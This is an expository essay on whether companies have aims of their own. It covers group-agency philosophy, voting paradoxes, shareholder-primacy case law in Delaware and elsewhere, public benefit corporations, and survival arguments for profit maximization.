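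Team production theory comes closer to giving the company an aim of its own, because the board Blair and Stout describe acts for the corporation rather than for any one group. Such a board might keep the company's original factory open because an earlier board promised to, even if the workers, shareholders and directors would all now privately prefer to close it. Keeping the factory open could then be the company's own aim, like the brewery's avoidance of debt. But that aim would come from how the board makes and keeps its decisions, not from the principle that everyone's interests count.

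## The view that a firm has attitudes its members do not share

Some philosophers argue that a company really can have an aim of its own, such as keeping its original factory open. They point out that the way a company makes decisions can produce a result that differs from what the people involved think. They don't think that companies have feelings or spirits.

Peter French made an influential version of this argument in 1979. He held that every company has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is a chart of who holds which position and who answers to whom. The other is a set of rules, usually found in company policy, for recognizing which decisions count as the company's. For example, the company buys a van when its purchasing manager signs an order that her position and company policy allow, but not when she buys one for her family.

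French thought that this structure also gives a company its own reasons. Suppose three executives vote to buy a steel mill. One wants a bigger department, another wants to please the chief executive, and the third owes the mill's owner a favour. The company has a long-standing policy of owning its main suppliers, and the purchase fits that policy. On French's account, the company bought the mill to secure its steel, though none of the executives voted for that reason. The lecture notes *Corporate Moral Agency* quote his conclusion that companies are moral persons with "whatever privileges, rights, and duties" such persons normally have.

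The conclusion that a company has all the rights of a person goes further than the argument, because a company could have reasons without having those rights. Critics also objected that real decisions often bypass the official organization chart. If the executives would have bought the mill whatever the policy was, the policy is only an excuse and does not explain the purchase. A case in which the company's procedures change what it does would better support French's view.

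### A sacrifice that nobody supports

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit found such cases in the way groups vote. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a company owned by its employees, who must decide whether to give up a pay raise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can all bear the loss of pay. Three employees hold these views:

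| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the raise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee is consistent in wanting to keep the raise, because each thinks one of the conditions fails. But each condition has the support of two of the three employees. If they vote directly on the raise, they keep it by three votes to none. If a chairperson instead holds a vote on each condition and derives the decision from the results, the company gives up the raise, which every employee thinks is a mistake.

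The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already described the problem in courts. Two of three judges may find that a defendant caused an injury, and two may find that the defendant had a duty of care, but only one may accept both points and hold the defendant liable. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group that adopts its members' majority view on every question risks contradicting itself, so to stay consistent it must sometimes overrule them.

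The employees might avoid the problem by voting only on the raise and ignoring the reasons. Pettit replies that this works for a single decision but not for a long series. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member would pay for more defence by cutting other spending, a second would cut defence to pay for more of the other spending, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's plan is consistent, but one majority opposes higher taxes, another wants more defence spending and a third wants more of the other spending. The party cannot do all three unless it borrows.

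Pettit generalizes from this example. A group with a purpose has to make judgments about how to pursue it, and its past judgments limit what it can consistently decide next. A group that ignored those limits would work against its own purpose, and neither members nor outsiders would take it seriously for long. It could sometimes stay consistent by dropping an earlier commitment, but if it always did so, nobody could rely on its word. Pettit concludes that groups with a lasting purpose will often let past decisions override what most members now think. This is plausible for companies, since one that promised a supplier five years of orders and then voted to buy elsewhere would soon have trouble finding suppliers.

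### What no voting rule can do

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, quotes the four conditions in their theorem, which come to this in plain words:

- The rule works for any consistent views that the members might hold.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views.
- It counts every member's views equally.
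- It settles each question only by the members' views on that question, and in the same way for every question.

When the questions are logically connected, as they are in the case of the raise, no rule can meet all four conditions.

A group therefore has to give something up. It could rely on its members lining up from left to right, so that the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, but List and Pettit see no reason to expect this even in a fairly like-minded group. It could require larger majorities. With four connected questions, a majority of more than three-quarters guarantees consistency, but three employees would have to be unanimous to reach it. They would keep the raise but have no common view about the danger, the protection or the loss of pay. The group could also let one member decide everything, but that would waste what the others know. List and Pettit prefer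 to let the answers to some questions depend on the answers to others, as the chairperson does.

Companies whose employees hold the same views can do that in several ways, with different results. A company that votes on the reasons gives up the raise. Another might vote on the raise itself, keep it, and then have to decide which of the conditions to reject. A third might look for the consistent set of answers closest overall to what its employees said. It would also keep the raise, but three sets of answers would tie for closest. Someone who knew what all the employees thought, but not how their company made decisions, could not predict whether it would buy the equipment.

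List and Pettit's case for group agents relies heavily on the claim that a group can hold a view its members do not share. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held instead that saying a group believes something is an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members do. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List accepts Quinton's account for opinion polls and for remarks such as "teenagers like Facebook". But the account fails for the company that votes on reasons, which concludes that the employees should give up the raise although none of them thinks so. List agrees that a group's views depend entirely on its members and on how they organize themselves. But the group's view on one question depends on what the members think about many connected questions, so one cannot find it by asking them about that question alone.

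### When a group counts as an agent

List defines an agent as something that has beliefs about its surroundings, has goals, and can pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. It need not be conscious. A belief is whatever part of the system represents the world, and a goal is whatever part guides action towards some result. In a company, a sales forecast might serve as a belief and a standing instruction to the planning department as a goal. Even a thermostat might qualify as an agent in a trivial way, which List doesn't consider a problem.

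List and Pettit also draw on a test proposed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Moen explains it in *Redundant Group Agency* with Dennett's example of a chess computer. An opponent who tried to predict the computer's next move by studying its circuits would probably never finish. It is far easier to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and then work out what a good player would do. On the interpretationist view of agency, something is an agent if treating it as one predicts and explains its behaviour better than any other method. Moen (2023) notes in *Groups as fictional agents* that List has since taken the more cautious view that successful prediction is only good evidence of agency.

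The caution is justified because, by the test alone, any reliable as-if objective, like that of the bakeries, could count as a real one. Pettit also requires that a group form its attitudes through its own internal organization and work to keep them consistent. Others can hold such a group to its word. People can fairly accuse a political party of breaking a commitment if it calls for both lower taxes and more spending on everything, but they can't accuse the public of this when polls show that it wants both, because every individual may hold a consistent view.

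List also accepts that a company, like a person, can be an agent and still have local lapses of reason. But we have independent grounds for expecting people to have beliefs and goals, whereas List puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a group is an agent. A crowd can stampede in one direction, for example, without our needing to suppose that it wanted to go there.

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, gives Apple as an example of a company that is a distinct agent, because it was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. The firing shows that Apple and Jobs were not the same agent. But the people who removed Jobs may have wanted him gone, in which case their own aims explain the decision. Kuipers recognizes that the firing can look like office politics, and replies that such politics may be how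 a company decides, much as competing signals in a brain settle on one response. Even if that is so, it gives no reason to think that Apple's aim differed from the aims of the people who won.

In *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, Roth (2014) doubts that social science can establish that group minds exist, because there are rival theories that mention only individuals. Roth thinks Pettit's argument works better from the members' point of view. If they want their group to achieve anything, they have to keep its decisions consistent, whatever social scientists find useful. But then Pettit has to explain why each member should go along with a decision she thinks is wrong.

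An employee might give up her raise because she expects to gain more in the long run from a company that keeps to its decisions. Pettit holds that the individual always decides whether to act for the group or for herself. The philosopher Carol Rovane gives the group a more equal standing, as if a person and her company could debate the choice within one mind. Pettit's account is easier to believe, since a company can act only through its employees. It also brings him close to the sceptics, because it implies that a group's decision has no effect unless individuals choose to carry it out.

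### Members who vote to get their way

List and Pettit's examples work only if members vote honestly, and Moen argues that they often have a reason not to. All three employees want to keep the raise. If A knows that the chairperson will take a vote on each condition, A can say that the danger is not serious. Since B already thinks so, the condition fails by two votes to one and everybody keeps the raise. B or C could get the same result by saying that the protection would not work.

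Moen develops the point with a university committee that must decide whether to give a junior academic a permanent job. The members agree that the candidate must be both a good researcher and a good teacher. One thinks she is both, another thinks she is only a good researcher, and the third thinks she is only a good teacher. With honest votes, she would get the job if the committee voted on the reasons but not if it voted on the decision. The results change once members vote for whatever brings about the group view they care about most:

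| | Members care most about the reasons | Members care most about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Committee votes on the reasons | She gets the job | She doesn't |
| Committee votes on the decision | She gets the job | She doesn't |

In the lower left cell, the two members with doubts vote to hire her because they want the committee to endorse her research or her teaching, and it can endorse both only if it also hires her. The procedure no longer affects the result. The members' wants explain it, and Moen sees nothing left for a group mind to explain. Moen adds in the 2023 paper that whoever chooses the questions has a similar power. A chairperson who wants to reject the candidate can put only the final decision to a vote.

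Strategic votes can also give a group beliefs that nobody in it holds. Moen imagines a party whose three members all know that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose any policy to cut emissions, so they vote against every premise that might support one, and the party officially denies what all its members believe. An observer who treated the party as a rational agent would be baffled, since the evidence was easy to find, but the members' motives explain the denial. List and Pettit compare the members of a group to the neurons in a brain, but members, unlike neurons, can misreport their beliefs to get the outcome they want.

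List and Pettit had already suggested two remedies for strategic voting. The first is for a group to choose a procedure that suits what its members care about, such as voting on the reasons when those matter most to them. Moen replies that the members' preferences would still determine the outcome. The second is to build a culture in which people approve of sincere votes and look down on strategic ones. Moen agrees that a group of honest voters would control its own views, but doubts that many groups can create such a culture. The members would have to know each other's real opinions, and a majority that has just got its way by voting strategically is unlikely to disapprove of strategic voting.

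This is a serious objection to Pettit's example, where any one employee could save the raise with a small lie that everyone would welcome. It is weaker in a large company, where different people answer different questions at different times. An engineer who estimates the risk of electrocution in January may not know what the finance department will say about pay in June. Directors who adopted a policy ten years ago could not have adjusted their votes to influence a choice that nobody foresaw. Moen also discusses what members have reason to do, but gives no figures on how often they do it. As for false beliefs, people often talk themselves into denying inconvenient facts, and we still treat them as agents.

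Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the impossibility results but concludes that group intentions are reducible to the members' attitudes. A person can tell us what she intends, so we don't need to know how her brain produced the intention. But a group can speak only through an individual, and Flanagan argues that we can therefore identify its intention only if we know its members' views and the rule that turns them into a decision. In Flanagan's view, group intentions are also not always rational, because the rules people actually use sometimes produce decisions that don't fit the group's reasons.

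Flanagan's main evidence comes from courts. In 1949 the United States Supreme Court decided *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* by majority vote, although the justices' published reasons, taken together, did not support the result. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent of "conflicting minorities in combination". Lawyers still treat the result as the Court's decision, so people evidently accept some mismatch between what a group decides and what it believes.

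The claim that we can identify a group's intentions only through its voting rule is less convincing. A bank that offered the debt-averse brewery a loan every year could learn that the brewery avoids debt without knowing how its board votes. Flanagan and List also mean different things by "reducible". Flanagan calls a group's view reducible if any rule connects it to the members' attitudes, including a rule of voting on the reasons. List calls it reducible only if it depends on what the members think about that same question. Both could accept that the company gives up the raise, that a rule produced this decision, and that no employee agrees with it.

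### From judgments to aims

The discursive dilemma is about judgments, and a company could reach judgments that its members reject while pursuing what they want. Pettit assumes a shared purpose and suggests that it consists of attitudes that the members hold and know one another to hold. Pettit (2023) later lists purposiveness first among five elements of group agency. So the dilemma can show that a company adopts means its members think are wrong, but it does not by itself show that the company has an end they do not share.

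The choice between the dirty and clean processes helps show how a firm's attitudes can differ from its members'. Suppose a company's written policy is to score each process by its profit minus a weight times its damage, and to use the process with the higher score. The three directors, an engineer, a banker and a lawyer, agree that the dirty process earns 150, but the board still has to settle the weight, the amount of damage and the profit from the clean process.

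| | Weight on damage | Damage | Clean profit | Dirty score | Clean score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 | 40 | 100 | 110 | 100 | Dirty |
| Banker | 0.5 | 60 | 100 | 120 | 100 | Dirty |
| Lawyer | 1 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 80 | Dirty |
| Board's majority on each figure | 1 | 60 | 100 | 90 | 100 | Clean |

Every director would choose the dirty process. But two of the three support each figure in the last row. If the board votes on the figures one at a time and follows its policy, the company uses the clean process. A company with the same three directors but no such policy would use the dirty one.

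No director shares the company's decision to use the clean process, so in that sense the decision is the company's own. But two of the three directors share the aim behind it, which depends on the weight given to damage. They also favour a weight of 1, and disagree with the company only about the facts.

A company could acquire an aim of its own if the weight itself came from earlier commitments. Suppose it once promised a town, in return for a permit, to treat the town's losses as its own. The directors vote on whether the promise was valid, whether it still binds the company and whether it covers river pollution. If they divide over these questions as the employees divided over the raise, the board's answers commit the company to giving the town's losses a weight of 1, though each director thinks the company owes the town less.

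A change of directors over time can also leave a firm with an attitude its members do not share, as it did at the brewery. New directors who all prefer a weight of 0.5 might keep applying their predecessors' weight of 1 because the town's permits depend on it.

The weight must also keep guiding the company's choices, because a commitment that affects only one decision is hardly an aim. An observer could test for this by watching which process the company chooses as the profit from the clean one changes. With 60 of damage, a weight of 1 favours the clean process whenever it earns more than 90, while a weight of 0.5 favours it only above 120. If the company chose the clean process at 95, 100 and 110 but switched to the dirty one at 85, its choices would fit the old policy but not the new directors' own weight.

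Moen's objection applies here too. If the directors could repeal the policy by a simple majority and lose nothing by it, they probably would. Or they might keep the policy but understate the profit from the clean process. The company's aim is then only as secure as the obstacles to doing either. It is safer if accountants outside the board estimate the profits, if changing the policy takes more than a simple majority, or if the town can sue.

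A defender of the contractual view could answer that each director obeys the policy to avoid trouble with the town, so individual aims explain everything. Those aims may well explain why the policy survives. But predicting which process the company will use also requires knowing the weight in the policy, which no director shares. This seems enough to say that the company has an objective of its own, though only in a modest sense that does not require it to feel anything about the river. Pettit describes groups of this kind as persons "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

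Few real companies have policies as exact as this one. Pettit notes that a group's goals typically don't come in degrees and cover only matters related to its purpose. "Never depend on a bank" and "keep the original factory open" are goals of this kind. They rule out some plans but don't rank the others, so a company could have several such goals and still have no objective function. Its directors could try to create one by voting on a ranking of the remaining plans, but majority preferences can be circular, with each plan losing to another.

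## What the law says a company is for

A company could have an aim because the law assigns it one, whatever its members want and however it makes decisions. Temple Law School's *The Purpose of a Corporation* gives the standard American answer, which is that a corporation exists to benefit its shareholders. Lawyers defend even charitable gifts on this ground, arguing that a good reputation brings in customers.

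This answer comes from fiduciary duty, which judges have worked out case by case, not from company charters. A Delaware charter must state the company's purpose, but most charters allow any lawful activity, as Laster (2024) explains in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*.

### Ford's surplus and craigslist's free listings

In the summer of 1916, the Ford Motor Company held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds and could expect to earn more than $60 million in the coming year. Henry Ford, who controlled the board, had decided to pay only the regular dividends of $1.2 million a year. He wanted to double the factory, build an iron smelter and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The price cut alone would reduce revenue by $48 million on 600,000 cars. John and Horace Dodge, brothers and minority shareholders, sued for a larger dividend and asked the court to stop the expansion.

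Ford could have argued that cheaper cars would win customers and pay off later. Instead he gave the impression in court that the company made too much money. Kawaguchi (2014) quotes the trial transcript, in which Ford confirmed an earlier statement that "a reasonable profit is right, but not too much".

In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (Ostrander, 1919), the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". It added that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it.

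Yet the court let Ford do most of what he wanted. It left wages, working hours and prices to the directors, and it lifted the trial court's ban on the expansion because "the judges are not business experts". It upheld only the order to pay a special dividend of about $19 million. The company could easily afford this, since the planned building work would still leave it with nearly $30 million in cash and bonds.

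Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence about profit a gratuitous remark. That seems fair, because earlier cases already let judges order a dividend when directors hoarded money the business could spare. The price cut went ahead, although it would cost shareholders more in one year than the dividend paid them.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many of the most important American company cases, faced a similar dispute in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010). The classified advertising site craigslist charged only for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, ran it largely as a community service and owned most of the shares. The auction company eBay bought 28.4 percent in 2004. Three years later eBay launched a rival site in the United States, as its agreement with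 the two men allowed. They asked eBay to sell its stake, and it refused.

Newmark and Buckmaster used their power as directors to respond in three ways. They adopted a poison pill that stopped eBay from buying more shares and made its existing shares harder to sell. They staggered the election of directors so that eBay could no longer choose one by itself. They also offered new shares to any shareholder who gave craigslist the first chance to buy their stock. Both men accepted and eBay declined, which reduced eBay's stake to 24.9 percent.

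The two men defended the poison pill as a way to protect craigslist's culture. According to Morris James' *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), a law firm's note on the case, the court did not accept that preserving a unique culture justified defensive measures. Chandler cancelled the pill and the share offer but let the staggered elections stand. He held that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for the benefit of its stockholders.

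But he did not order craigslist to charge for more of its listings, and eBay had not asked him to. In both cases, the people in control lost when they used their power against a minority shareholder, but kept their unusual way of doing business.

### Why judges seldom overrule directors

The main reason is the business judgment rule, under which a court presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court upholds any decision that has a rational business purpose, even one that turned out badly.

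Judges examine a decision more closely when directors have a personal interest in it, and may require them to prove that it was entirely fair. They also apply a stricter test to takeover defences, because directors may be trying to save their own jobs.

*Nemec v. Shrader*, a 2010 case, shows how much freedom the rule gives directors. A company was about to sell one of its businesses for about $700 a share. Before the sale closed, its directors used a contractual right to buy back retired executives' shares for $162.46 each, which left another $60 million for everyone else. The retirees sued and lost. Laster comments that the directors could just as well have let the retirees keep their shares if they believed that current employees would then work harder and stay longer, and the rule would have protected that decision too.

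In 1968 an Illinois court used similar reasoning in *Shlensky v. Wrigley*. The president of the Chicago Cubs refused to install lights for night games, reportedly because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect on the neighbourhood. A shareholder sued, arguing that this cost the team money. The judges dismissed the case, pointing out that a worse neighbourhood might eventually hurt attendance and the value of the ballpark.

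Lynn Stout, who co-developed team production theory, concluded from such cases that the duty to maximize shareholder value is a myth. She argued that lawyers should stop teaching *Dodge* as good law, because its famous sentence was unnecessary to the result and courts almost never enforce such a duty. Hart and Zingales treat the duty to shareholders as real, but think it allows a company to serve shareholders' social concerns as well as their financial interests.

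Much of the disagreement with Stout disappears if we distinguish, as Laster does, between the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, and the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies afterwards. Stout is right that the test is very easy to pass. But Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in 2015 that directors must make stockholder welfare "their sole end" within the limits of their discretion. Directors therefore have a duty to pursue stockholder welfare even when a court would not hold them liable for failing to do so.

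Judges do enforce the instruction strictly in one situation. In 1985 the directors of the cosmetics company Revlon favoured one buyer partly because it promised to support the price of notes the company had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once directors have decided to sell a company for cash, they must get the best price for its shareholders. Helping lenders might benefit a company that will need to borrow again, but Revlon's shareholders were about to be bought out and would gain nothing from its future credit.

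### Shareholders who own the whole economy

The cases so far leave open which shareholders the directors should have in mind. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, raised this question when he sued Mark Zuckerberg and the company's other directors. Most of Meta's publicly traded shares belonged to institutions that also owned shares in many other companies. McRitchie argued that sensible investors diversify, and that their returns then depend much more on the whole economy than on any one company. He concluded that if Meta's directors owed a duty to its shareholders, they should avoid profits that were outweighed by the harm to the rest of the economy.

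McRitchie relied on news reports about Meta's internal documents. One report described research linking heavier use of Instagram to worse body image in one in three teenage girls. Another described a change to Facebook that made people use it more but also made it "an angrier place", according to an internal memo. McRitchie also pointed out that Meta had spent $44 billion buying back shares in 2021, compared with the $5 billion the board said it spent on safety.

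He also argued that Zuckerberg had a conflict of interest. Zuckerberg held 13.6 percent of Meta's equity, worth about $67.6 billion, but controlled most of the votes. Zuckerberg would gain from a policy that helped Meta and hurt other companies, while a diversified shareholder might lose. If judges agreed, the directors would lose the protection of the business judgment rule and have to prove that their whole business model was fair.

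Meta's directors replied that the law required them to manage the company for its own shareholders' benefit. The judge, Travis Laster, had to assume that McRitchie's factual claims were true, but still dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors serve the stockholders of their own company, as investors in that company. He thought no Delaware judge had needed to say so before, because everyone took it for granted.

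Laster found this assumption throughout the earlier cases. Revlon had recently given its shareholders notes in exchange for some of their shares, so many noteholders were probably still shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court nevertheless told the directors to ignore the notes. Likewise, the retirees in *Nemec* could not use their position as shareholders to protect their interests as former employees.

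Takeover cases supported the same conclusion. Judges in these cases examine what the target's shareholders receive. An investor who owns equal stakes in the buyer and the target gains nothing from a high price, because she pays it through one company and receives it through the other. If directors served such investors, judges would ask only whether the merger created value overall. Judges also generally welcome directors who own a lot of shares in their company, though under McRitchie's theory those shares would create a conflict of interest.

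Judges in most of the takeover cases probably said nothing about diversified investors because nobody had asked them to. Those cases are therefore weaker evidence than *Revlon*, where the directors had tried to protect something that many of their shareholders owned.

Laster also traced the duty back to the early nineteenth century. In an 1832 case, the judge held that the directors of a New York coal company could be liable for its losses after they used its money to speculate in stocks. Laster concluded that investors entrust directors with capital, and that directors must try to increase its value. He wrote that investors "do not entrust their hopes and dreams to the corporation". Strictly speaking, the duty is to the corporation for the benefit of its shares, and the people who own them at any moment are "incidental".

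McRitchie also asked the court to change the law, at least for companies as important as Meta. Laster could not, because Delaware Supreme Court decisions bound him, but he also found the proposal unconvincing. He argued that serving investors who own a company's competitors could harm customers, a concern raised in the debate over common ownership, and that shareholders may be no better than voters at agreeing on how to solve social problems.

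He took harm to outsiders seriously but thought Delaware company law was the wrong tool for preventing it. If Delaware tried to regulate such harm for the whole country, companies that objected could incorporate in another state. Laws on pollution or product safety are harder to escape, and Delaware supports them by forbidding directors to break the law knowingly for profit. Some economically minded lawyers have argued that managers should treat a small fine as a price and pay it, but Laster wrote that this argument "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law". Suppose a statute banned the dirty process but set a fine of only 30. The company would earn 120 after paying it, compared with 100 from the clean process, but Delaware would still forbid its directors to choose the dirty process.

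Founders who agree with McRitchie can write his rule into their company's charter. Laster suggested wording for three versions. A charter could limit the company to businesses that do not profit by harming the economy, restrict the directors' powers to promoting the welfare of diversified investors, or specify that directors owe their duties to stockholders as diversified investors. The usual objective is therefore only a default, though changing it at Meta would have required Zuckerberg's support.

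CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the result unsurprising but raises the concern that Laster's broad wording casts doubt on what boards may choose to do. Laster wrote that directors can consider society and the economy when this helps the company in the long run, since a company that became a pariah would be unlikely to keep its value. The doubt is about whether a board may choose to prevent harm at lasting expense to its shareholders.

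### A shareholder with no other interests

The shareholder in these cases is a legal simplification. Suppose an investor owns a hundredth of the company choosing between the clean and dirty processes, and a hundredth of a downstream fishery that would suffer all 60 of the damage. The dirty process would earn her 0.5 more through the company but cost her 0.6 through the fishery, so she would want the clean process even if she cared only about money. But the directors owe their duty to her only as an owner of their company, and in that role she gains from the dirty process.

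The simplification leaves out the shareholder's moral concerns as well as her fishery. Laster describes the duty as "inherently financial", although Strine's phrase "stockholder welfare" sounds like Hart and Zingales's aim. Even if every shareholder secretly wanted the clean process, that alone would not change the default. They would have to change the charter, elect directors who could find a business reason for the process, or persuade the present board that ignoring them would be bad for the company.

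The legal aim is also not quite the same as market value. Delaware judges tell directors to maximize a company's long-term value, but largely leave it to the directors to estimate that value honestly. In 2011 the Court of Chancery let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas company, keep a poison pill in place against an offer well above the market price because they believed the company was worth more. The court allowed this even though many shareholders might have wanted to sell.

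### An attempt to write the rule down

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes influential summaries of American law called restatements. Section 2.01 of its draft restatement on corporate governance describes a corporation's objective as increasing its economic value within the law. The draft gives two versions of who should benefit, because many states have constituency statutes and others, including Delaware, do not.

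In states without such a statute, a company is meant to benefit its shareholders, though in doing so it may consider workers, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. In states with one, a company may also pursue value for those groups, as far as the statute allows. In both, it may spend a reasonable amount on charity or public welfare, even if this does not make the company more valuable.

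Bainbridge, who defends the contractual view, criticized the draft for weakening the rule that directors should maximize shareholders' wealth. The passage on charity seems to go further than Delaware's cases. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), for example, the Court of Chancery allowed a large gift, which Laster attributes to the directors' rational belief that it would help the company. The Institute's members approved the section in 2022. A restatement does not bind courts, so section 2.01 becomes law only where judges choose to follow it.

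### Britain and Germany

Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to act in the way she honestly thinks most likely to promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole". The members are usually the shareholders. In doing so, she must have regard to other matters, including the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. If a company's constitution gives it some other purpose, she must pursue that purpose instead.

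Section 172 requires directors to think about workers and neighbours, whereas in most American companies directors may do so but don't have to. But it gives neither group a right to sue, and directors decide how much weight to give each group's interests. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity that had bought a few shares in the oil company Shell, asked the High Court in London for permission to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. The judge refused, largely because directors have to balance many considerations and courts are badly placed to do it for them.

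German law is closer to stakeholder theory. A large German company has a management board that runs it and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. Under Germany's corporate governance code, both boards are to act in the best interests of the enterprise, taking into account its shareholders, workforce and other stakeholders. Companies may depart from many of the code's recommendations if they explain why, but this principle reflects a long-standing view of German company law.

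Of the three systems, Germany's comes closest to giving the firm an interest separate from its shareholders'. But "the interest of the enterprise" does not rank a company's options, so the members of the supervisory board have to rank them by bargaining. Workers have a strong voice where their representatives hold half the seats, but the shareholders' side can still outvote them because it can normally choose the chair, who can break a tie.

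### Companies with a public purpose in their charters

Delaware calls its version of the benefit corporation a public benefit corporation. State law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter.

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, is a very large company with a stated public benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it first sold shares to the public, describes that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Such a purpose can change. Willison (2026) found that the company's 2021 charter instead named humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

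The law requires less of the directors than this language might suggest. The filing says the company must balance the three interests, while Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* emphasizes the latitude Delaware law gives the board. Both descriptions are accurate, because the statute requires directors to weigh the interests but doesn't set how much weight each one gets. A director meets the duty if her decision is informed and disinterested, and if someone of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

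Under the statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares at $83 each in an offering that closed in November, so at that price about 24,100 shares would be enough. Someone harmed by the company's AI who owned no shares could not bring this claim, though she might have others under ordinary law.

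The public benefit corporation form matters most when doing good is expensive. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) includes an example from the law professor Stavros Gadinis about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk unfit to run the company, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the public's interest against the price, though they could still decide to accept the offer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

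The record of constituency statutes suggests that who chooses the directors may matter more than how their duty is worded. At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board. A company organized by the founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. According to the filing, neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits, so the shareholders entitled to the profits do not choose most of the directors.

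This removes one reason for a board to put profit first, but it doesn't guarantee that the board will put the public first. The founders also own ordinary shares, and the company still needs investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, how secure the public purpose is depends partly on what the founders and employees want.

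### What directors may still decide

Suppose the clean and dirty processes are both lawful, and the directors of an ordinary Delaware company choose the clean one, which earns 50 less this year. If they honestly believe a cleaner reputation will eventually bring in more than 50, a court will almost certainly leave the decision alone, even if the directors turn out to be wrong. It would equally protect a board that doubted this and chose the dirty process.

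The directors face a much greater legal risk if they announce that shareholders will be permanently poorer and that the neighbours' loss of 60 matters more. Ford, Newmark and Buckmaster all weakened their cases by being frank about their aims. The directors of a public benefit corporation could give the same reason openly. They could also weigh the neighbours' losses and still choose the dirty process.

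The law gives an ordinary American company an objective, its own long-term value for the benefit of its shareholders. It rules out theft, deliberate lawbreaking and, when the company is sold for cash, favouring someone else over the shareholders. In everyday business it leaves directors to forecast what will be valuable, and a forecast about reputation or employees' loyalty can support either process. The legal duty alone therefore doesn't establish whether companies maximize profit.

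## Whether firms behave as if they were maximizing profit

Many economists expect companies to maximize profit whatever the law says or managers intend, because those that don't should eventually go out of business. If they are right, competition makes firms behave as if profit were their objective, as it did with the bakeries that set their prices by habit.

### The argument from survival

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, and an economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will move there too, even though no traveller changes course.

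Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that she has not changed the size of her staff. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. The average firm therefore ends up using less labour, as the textbook predicts, even though no firm cut its staff in response to the higher wages.

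In a 1953 essay, Friedman argued that firms behave as if they were maximizing their expected returns, just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion. He thought a firm that did not come close to this would be unlikely to last. He saw little point in asking businesspeople how they make decisions, and compared it to asking people in their eighties to explain their long lives.

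Alchian himself concluded only that a firm needs to make a profit to survive, not that it needs to make the largest possible profit. The fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing. Firms also copy whatever seems to work for others, such as a customary markup on costs, which only brings them up to the best practice already in use. Alchian compared firms that improve by trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a pile of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the pile.

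Even long survival is weak evidence that a firm has made good decisions. In an example that Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of people toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and the leaders would be ahead only by luck.

### How the most profitable policy can end in bankruptcy

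Friedman's argument assumes that maximizing profit helps a firm survive. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) shows that it can make a firm less likely to survive. The paper defines profit as the money that owners and investors can expect to take out of a firm, with later payments counting for less. Money left in the firm protects it against losses but doesn't count as profit until it is paid out, so a firm that maximizes profit may pay out money it later needs to survive.

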